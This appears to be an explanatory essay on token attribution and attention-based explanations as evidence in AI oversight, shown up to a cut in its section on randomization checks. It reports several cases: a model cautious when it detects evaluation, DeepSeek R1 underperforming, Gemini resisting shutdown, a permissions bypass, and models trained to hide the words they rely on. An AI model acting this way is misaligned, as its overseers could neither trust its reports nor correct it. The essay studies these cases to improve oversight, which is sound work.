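# When token-level attributions can be trusted as evidence about model reasoning during oversight

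## What token attributions measure and what an overseer wants from them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token attribution gives every token the model read a score for how much it mattered to a particular output. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map, with darker shading on higher-scoring tokens. Dozens of methods produce such scores. Many date from the 2010s and began with image classifiers, where they scored pixels.

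People who oversee AI systems care about these scores because the models are otherwise hard to interpret. If a model turns down a loan application, or reports that a piece of code is safe when it isn't, a score for each word of the input seems to help explain the output. How useful the scores are depends on the conclusion the overseer wants to draw. It is easiest to show that the scores are related at all to what the model learned in training. It is harder to show that the output relied on a certain word, and much harder still to show why the model did what it did, which is what an overseer who suspects deception needs to know.

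### How the methods arrive at a score

An attribution explains a single number, F, which is usually the probability that the model gives to one particular next token. F depends on the input x, in which the model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers. If an answer is several sentences long, someone has to choose which output token to explain, and the scores for one output token may not hold for the token next to it.

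Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain, because the model already computes them. An attention mechanism combines information from several positions in the text, and each position's attention weight is its share of the total, so the weights sum to one. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that these weights describe one step of the computation, and that by then the representation at each position may already include information from other tokens. A high weight on the twelfth position therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the twelfth token mattered much. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain anything.

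The gradient is the rate at which F would change if a token's embedding changed very slightly. An embedding has many coordinates, so the gradient is a vector, and researchers often use its length as the token's score. Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change to the token would change the output, from saliency, which is what the actual token contributed to the output. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and gradient times input estimates saliency.

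Both run into trouble when F has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have made a difference. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ (a blank input, such as all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

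IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and i indexes the coordinates. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its coordinates. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral well enough. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness.

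A token's leave-one-out score is the difference in F between a run on the full text and a run with that token removed or blanked out. Scoring every token in a text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs and no gradients.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Start from nothing, put the tokens in one at a time in some order, and note how much F changes when token i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over every possible order:

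φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of separate contributions, only this one meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature whose effect is larger in one model than in another never gets less credit in that model. The exact calculation takes about 2ⁿ evaluations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that this is generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so anyone who wants Shapley values for a real prompt estimates them from a sample of orders.

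Integrated gradients, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values all need a replacement for a missing token. A black image is a fairly natural replacement for a photograph, but text has no blank word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text among the options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

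### Two cues, either of which is enough

A small example, which one can work through by hand, shows how far apart the methods can land. Suppose a model gives a cautious answer whenever something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Let x1 be 1 if the prompt contains the word "evaluation" and 0 if not, let x2 do the same for "benchmark", and let F be the probability of a cautious answer:

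F = x1 + x2 − x1·x2

F is 1 if the prompt contains either word or both, and 0 if it contains neither. The actual prompt contains both, so the input is (1,1).

The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 − x2, which is 0 when x2 is 1. Multiplying by the input leaves it at 0. Leave-one-out gives F(1,1) − F(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The function is symmetric, so "benchmark" gets 0 as well.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline follows the line from (0,0) to (1,1), where both coordinates equal α. The gradient with respect to x1 along this line is 1 − α, which integrates to 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding "evaluation" first raises F from 0 to 1, and adding it second leaves F at 1, so its average contribution is 0.5. Both methods split the total rise of 1 equally between the two words.

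F doesn't determine the attention weights. Two models could both compute F, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two words and the other with 0.5 and 0.5.

Each of these answers is right by its own definition. Deleting "evaluation" from the prompt doesn't change the probability, so a score of 0 is correct. Going from a prompt with neither word to a prompt with both raises the probability by 1, and because the two words have identical roles, each gets 0.5. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows a small network with the same behaviour at (1,1) and treats the zeros as a failure, since they understate the importance of features whose effect has saturated. That's fair if the goal is to divide credit for the output, but for someone who wants to know what deleting one word would do, 0 is correct and 0.5 is misleading.

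It helps to put a second function next to the first, x1·x2, for a model that turns cautious only if both words appear.

| Score of each cue at (1,1) | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can be the same for two models that would respond in opposite ways if one word were deleted. Leave-one-out distinguishes those two models, but it gives 0 both to a word the model ignores and to a cue whose deletion changes nothing because another cue remains. An overseer who relies on it might therefore conclude that the cautious answer had nothing to do with signs of a test. Deleting both cues at once would reveal the mistake, but a 1,000-token prompt contains almost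 500,000 pairs of tokens, and a model may use more than two cues.

Sarpong and Commey use x1·x2 as a worked example under the heading "Disagreement Without Error". When they move the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0), integrated gradients assign everything to x2, because only x2 changes between the baseline and the input. With the either-is-enough function, the same move gives both cues 0, since F is already 1 at the new baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree with each other. For min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, integrated gradients assign the whole result to x1, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

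Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two heat maps conflict, both may still be correct, because they may measure different things. Anyone who presents a heat map as evidence should therefore state the method, the baseline and the output it explains.

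### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution score can be correct by its own definition and still give a poor picture of how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation describes how the model reached that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than having no explanation.

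In Jacovi and Goldberg's other thought experiment, a heat map highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have, by construction, no connection to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval of an explanation nor improved performance by its users is evidence of faithfulness. This matters a good deal in oversight, because the person reading the heat map often has a suspicion already and will find a highlighted "audit" or "secret" very convincing.

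Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that treating a heat map as faithful means assuming that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They don't endorse this assumption, and the two-cue function violates it, since the effect of "evaluation" depends entirely on whether "benchmark" is also present. Researchers can test faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those words (sufficiency). But Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. That seems the right approach for an overseer, though how faithful the method needs to be depends on what the overseer does next.

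### What an overseer does with a score

In debugging, a misleading attribution does little harm. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined language-model errors on realistic benchmarks and found that masking about two of the top-scored input tokens, on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token. A developer can rewrite those words and see at once whether the error goes away. If the heat map was misleading, the developer loses a few minutes.

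Monitoring a model in use is harder, partly because many users reach it only through a company's interface and can't compute gradients. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers auditors in legal, medical and regulatory settings a way to estimate how sensitive the output is to each input token without access to the model's internals. The same prompt can produce different answers by chance, so the method works with distributions of outputs.

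After an incident, the investigator wants to know what triggered it. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes a tool for long conversations in which a model ended up helping with something unsafe. The tool scores the user's tokens and turns as evidence for the failure. It uses the model's own turns as context but can't score them. This suits the tool's purpose, which is to find the user's part in the failure, but it also means the tool can't trace a failure to something the model itself wrote earlier.

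Clearing a model for release is the most demanding use of token attributions, because the overseer needs reassurance about prompts nobody has tried. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) quote the sort of statement that appears in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models: "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They observe that this is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not seen doing so as legitimate.

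These uses call for claims of different strength.

Dependence is the claim that the scores depend on what the model learned. One way to test it is to compute a heat map for a loan application, replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, and compute the heat map again. If the two maps look much the same, the pattern came from the text or the method rather than from training. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

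Reliance is the claim that the output depended on a given token. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and an overseer can test this directly. Their automated pipeline runs 5 to 15 such edits for each odd behaviour it finds and counts how often the behaviour recurs, typically over 30 responses. AI agents given tools that read a model's internal activity predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents given only the transcript. Those tools aren't token attributions, but the result is a good reason to run the edit whenever possible.

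Reason is the claim that a particular consideration is why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating alarming behaviour in models, describes a mathematics test whose documentation mentions consequences for deployment if the model scores too well. DeepSeek R1 underperformed, which would be worrying if it was trying to avoid those consequences. Investigation showed that R1 had often taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform. Any decent attribution method should give the documentation a high score in either case, because the output relied on it. The scores would be accurate but would not help the overseer determine which explanation was right.

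Experiments can still provide evidence about a model's reasons when rival explanations predict different results. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down. If the model was trying to preserve itself, a clearer instruction should have made little difference. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, which fits a model that had been confused about its main task. The evidence came from an edit designed to distinguish between the two explanations. A heat map of the original prompt might have been useful for suggesting which sentence to edit.

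### Why deception is a claim about reasons

Overseers worry about deception in which a model asserts something it represents as false or conceals an aim. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, counting any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so an invented citation qualifies even if nothing in the model aimed to mislead. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both an intention to deceive and the corresponding behaviour. The wider definition is useful for cataloguing harms but less useful for deciding what to do about a model, because it groups together problems that need different remedies. Shi and colleagues note that better training signals may fix a bad habit, while a model that pursues a goal by misleading people needs constraints on that goal.

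Their own example shows why the text alone can't establish deception. A model falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced something that sounded likely. It may have had the negative evidence and agreed with the user anyway, because training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective that the false belief served, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so calling it deception is a claim about which process produced it, and therefore about the model's reasons.

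*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Only the poker player is deceiving in the paper's sense. The paper then considers a model that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. A token attribution should give the name the top score, and deleting the name should stop the wrong answers. These results would be strong evidence that the model relies on the name. But Smith and colleagues think this model is probably executing a trained response, much like the opossum, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Showing that it deceives as the poker player does would require evidence that its behaviour changes with what the listener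 seems to know or suspect.

The same mistake is easy to make with real incidents. Testers fed Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results that defamed Anthropic, its developer, and the model made up other results in their place. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports Anthropic's finding that the model had treated the defamatory passage as a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model, and that training had taught it to ignore such text. Without that finding, the behavior looks like a cover-up, and a heat map with the passage shaded dark would have strengthened that impression.

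Concealment is hard to detect with token attributions because an attribution explains an output token, and a model that leaves something out produces no token for it. An overseer can instead score the input against the sentence the model should have written, but only if someone knows what that sentence is. Shi and colleagues describe the same obstacle in building tests of deception. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission.

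## The dispute over attention weights in text classifiers

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights could show which words made a model call a film review negative, an easier question than whether a model had deceived someone. Most of the models they studied had only one or two attention layers, so part of the dispute is now only of historical interest. But the experiments are simple enough to follow in full, and the main problem they uncovered remains.

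Attention entered language processing through machine translation, where Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it in 2014. They plotted which source words got the most weight as the system produced each translated word. The source word with the most weight was often the one being translated, so the plots seemed to show how the model worked. Researchers soon drew attention heat maps for many other tasks, usually assuming that the words with the most weight were responsible for the output.

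Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text once forwards and once backwards and produces a hidden state (a list of numbers) for each token. A single attention layer gives each hidden state hₜ a weight αₜ and adds them up, and a final layer with parameters θ turns the sum into a prediction:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

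Here σ converts a score into a probability. The tasks were classification (for instance, whether a film review is positive, or whether a hospital discharge summary indicates diabetes), question answering, and inference, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately, so the hidden state for "waste" contains information only about that word.

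"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The paper tested both conditions.

### Agreement with other scores

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens by attention weight and again by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. They repeated the comparison with leave-one-out scores. The table gives average correlations for five of the datasets, with a range where the result differed between classes.

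| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings order a little over two thirds of all pairs the same way, compared with half expected by chance. On 20 Newsgroups they agree on about 55% of pairs. With the averaging encoder, they agree on more than 80% on both datasets.

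The contrast between the encoders is the most informative part of the result. Both models have an attention layer, but only the BiLSTM's hidden state at "waste" can contain information from the rest of the review. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the main cause of the low correlations.

The low correlations show that attention in a BiLSTM measures something different from gradients and leave-one-out scores, but not which score is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores aren't the truth about a model either, and in the two-cue example correct methods gave different answers. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a retrospective on several such disputes, reports a later objection by Neely and colleagues that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace's results partly answer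 this objection, because on every dataset except SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with leave-one-out. They also pointed out that if the many irrelevant words in a long text had added noise to τ, that noise should have lowered the other correlations too. Still, attention and gradients might agree on the top few words, which are the ones people look at, and τ over the whole text wouldn't reveal that.

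### Predictions that survive a change of weights

For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts, the prediction hardly changed even though the model had put a large weight on one word.

Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap at all. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and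 the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 (very negative) both times. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the score by a median of 0.006.

The one clear exception was that changing the attention weights did change the prediction when the model judged that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that indicate diabetes with high precision. If the model stops attending to those words, little else in the document can replace them.

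### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights on two grounds.

One objection is that attention weights aren't a separate input that someone can set at will. The model computes them, using parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace found new weights for one text at a time, without showing that any single trained model would produce them. (Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that the model's own attention parameters might make such weights very unlikely.)

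The other objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. A binary classifier reduces its input to one number, and the average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so many weightings unsurprisingly produce the same number. For example, let sₜ = θ · hₜ be the score the model would produce if position t had all the weight. If three words have s = 3, 1 and −1, then weights of 0, 1 and 0 give a total of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The predictions are identical, but the two heat maps highlight no word in common, because one equation doesn't determine three unknowns.

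Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on the classification tasks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They retrained each BiLSTM with uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. On IMDB, F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.879, and on Diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706. On 20 Newsgroups it fell from 0.942 to 0.934, and on AG News, a set of news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the last two datasets, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This somewhat weakens the earlier results, because the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's data came from 20 Newsgroups, where attention made almost no difference.

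Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies by chance. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, for patients without the diagnosis, they varied a great deal between models. This variation makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients look less remarkable. But it is also a problem for anyone who wants to read the heat map, since retraining the same model on the same data could produce a quite different map.

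The third test met their own objection about swapped weights. They trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as far as possible from the original's. The training loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where the first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, the second is the distance between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the distance counts. On IMDB, one such adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, practically the same as the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On SST the weights could move almost any distance at little cost. On Diabetes an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 kept the original F1 of 0.775, but pushing the divergence to 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated, though less easily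 than the text-by-text search had suggested.

In the remaining test, attention weights from one model guide a much simpler one, which processes each word separately from its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, the simpler model should do well with those weights.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
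| BiLSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights worked poorly on every dataset except Anemia, where the adversary was closer to the original model and a few words usually determine the label.

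This is good evidence that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary. They depend on what the model learned, including which words are informative about the label. The same result is weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the guided model as showing a kind of token importance "which is not model-dependent", but an overseer wants to know what one particular model did. The IMDB adversary's weights are nearly useless to a model that is given only one word at a time, yet the adversary used them and classified reviews as accurately as the original. A BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and attend there, in which case the heat map highlights the wrong word.

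### Erasing the weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim about attention, that a weight shows how much the hidden state at that position matters to the output. It does not test whether the weight reveals anything about the original word. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero in a trained classifier, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The datasets were Yahoo questions sorted by topic and star ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten classes each.

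Erasing the largest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, which supports reading attention weights as a sign of importance. But in 84 to 90% of test documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class. These figures come from models whose last attention layer weights sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, so the largest weight often covers a substantial part of the text. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread out, as in the two-cue problem. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

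They therefore erased attention weights cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the number of documents where the gradient ranking changed the class sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did. In some of these models, the class changed only after most of the text had been removed, whichever of the two rankings was used.

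When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, so that the attention layer worked directly on separate words, the predicted class changed after far fewer erasures, and ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace's earlier results with an averaging encoder were consistent with this. In 2020, Mohankumar and colleagues observed that the hidden states of an LSTM tend to be very similar to each other. If the states are nearly the same, it hardly matters how a model weighs them. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained a model to keep its hidden states distinct, erasing the highly weighted ones changed its decisions more easily.

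### Two meanings of "explanation"

By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Attention in a BiLSTM correlates weakly with other importance scores, and accurate models with quite different weights exist, at least for some tasks. The two sides disagreed about how freely the weights can vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter have the better evidence on this question, because they trained whole models and compared the results with ordinary variation between training runs.

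Much of the remaining dispute concerned the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace meant a faithful account of which inputs were responsible for the output. If two incompatible heat maps fit the same prediction equally well, neither can be that account. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers use "explanation" to mean a plausible story about a decision, like the reasons people give for their past actions without knowing what their neurons did. There can be many plausible stories, so finding another doesn't refute the first, and the way to evaluate them is to ask people. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also grant that it makes sense to demand a unique answer under the stricter definition, and that their own adversarial models should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

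An overseer needs the stricter sense. A more recent measurement in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a method for testing attributions on language models, supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against relying on human approval. For three models, with about 400 inference problems each, Basu and Chakraborty measured how well the top-scoring tokens matched the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the answer, and how well those tokens preserved the model's prediction. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value. A sample of that size might miss a weak correlation but would not miss a strong one.

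Bastings and Filippova thought the participants in the dispute had skipped a more basic question, which was what the explanation is for and who will use it. In most of the papers, the goal was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed gradient, propagation and deletion methods for that purpose. These methods typically take account of the whole computation from input to output, and the simplest needs about one extra line of code. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that people kept judging attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. They still considered attention worth studying for what it does inside a model. They also cited an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people complete a task faster, which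 is a different goal with a different user.

The dispute also concerns whether text classification was the right task for testing attention. Vashishth and colleagues showed in 2019 that random attention weights do little harm to a text classifier, while uniform weights badly damage a translation system. Attention may therefore be more informative in tasks that depend on it. But another 2019 study found that, even in translation, gradient-based scores matched source and target words better than attention did.

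The most troubling work for oversight in their survey is a 2020 method by Pruthi and colleagues for producing deceptive attention weights. They trained models to put little attention on a set of "impermissible" words while demonstrably still relying on them. A model trained this way could use an applicant's gender while putting almost no attention on the words that reveal it. Low attention on a word is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored it, particularly if whoever trained the model had a reason to hide that it relied on the word.

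### Many layers and many heads

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has many sets of attention weights rather than one. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate weights in parallel. Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small by current standards, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 512 sets of weights for each position. Each layer also mixes information between positions before passing it to the next, so the problem that this mixing caused in a single BiLSTM encoder grows with depth.

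Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights in all layers back to the input words. It averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix of weights, W. A transformer also adds each position's previous representation back in after the attention step (the residual connection), and rollout accounts for this by mixing W half and half with the identity matrix I. Then it multiplies the layers together:

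A = 0.5W + 0.5I, R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

In an example with two words and two layers, word 1 can attend only to itself, and word 2 gives word 1 a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Accounting for the residual connection halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.1, and word 2's weights on itself become 0.6 and 0.9. The rollout score of word 1 is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Someone looking only at the last layer would see 0.2 and miss most of the information that passed from word 1 to word 2 in the first layer.

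Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. Raw attention's rank correlation with this ranking was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71, and attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities, reached 0.70. The gains almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model they used for sentiment classification. There, last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

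Rollout assumes that information moves through the model in proportion to the attention weights, which is not quite true. It ignores the size of the vectors that the weights multiply and what the layers between the attention steps do to them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method to study transformers, treats its results as only an approximation of how the hidden states evolve.

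In models that write text, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so early tokens accumulate attention whatever they contain, as word 1 does in the example. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this and suggested correcting for the number of positions available. Rollout also ignores the output. If a model is about to write "safe" or "unsafe", the rollout map at that position is the same whichever word one wants to explain. *AtMan* (2023) adapts rollout to generative models and compares it with the paper's own method, which perturbs attention and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method.

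### What large weights mean in current models

Current language models direct much of their attention to a token with no meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B fell on the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a token's contribution depends on both its weight and the length of its vector. For example, a start token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.05 contributes 0.04, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in a head of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head puts its attention on the start token, which has the shortest vector, and so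 adds very little. A large weight can therefore mean that the head is doing very little. Attention to the start token also limits how far information spreads. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the other positions were affected much more if the start token had first been removed.

Attention sinks also depend on the model's architecture. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a gate after the attention step, which can directly reduce a head's output, removed the sink from models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. When an overseer compares raw attention in two models, the differences may therefore come from architecture and have little to do with what either model learned about the task.

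The 2019 experiments changed the attention weights of classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did something similar to small generative models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. They first replaced articles, prepositions and punctuation marks with a newline character. This made predictions of later words worse, although how much the effect differed from that of replacing other words varied by model. They then left the text unchanged and added a bonus to the attention scores of those same tokens. Attention to them rose by 16 to 24%, but the models' behaviour mostly stayed the same. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no effect, the 3B version showed some early signs of harm, and gains and losses cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the model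 computes at their positions, and much less because of how much attention they receive. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The experiment also shifted attention towards a whole class of tokens, which is a less precise change than moving it from one suspicious word to another.

None of this rules out using attention patterns to train a detector or a predictor of influence, since neither use requires a raw weight to equal importance. Raw attention also sometimes does better than its critics would expect. Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all layers and heads in seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. On short film-review sentences, attention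 beat plain gradients, which doesn't fit well with the advice to use gradients instead. But it preserved the prediction better than a random selection only 45% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% is chance. On long reviews, the figure for one Qwen model was 95%. For Llama 3.2 on inference problems, it was 86% when they deleted the remaining words and 43% when they replaced them with words from other texts, so the same attention scores did much better or slightly worse than random depending on how the test removed words.

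## Comparing attributions with those of a randomized model

At a minimum, a heat map should depend on what the model learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter found some evidence that attention weights do, but a more direct test is to erase what the model learned and see whether the heat map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers, where the scores belong to pixels, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Several popular methods did worse than their users would have expected.

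### Two ways to remove what a model learned

The most obvious way to randomize a model is to replace its trained weights with random numbers. In the cascading version of this test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layer nearest the output, recomputed the heat map, then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also randomized each layer on its own, leaving the rest as trained, to see which layers a method's maps depend on.

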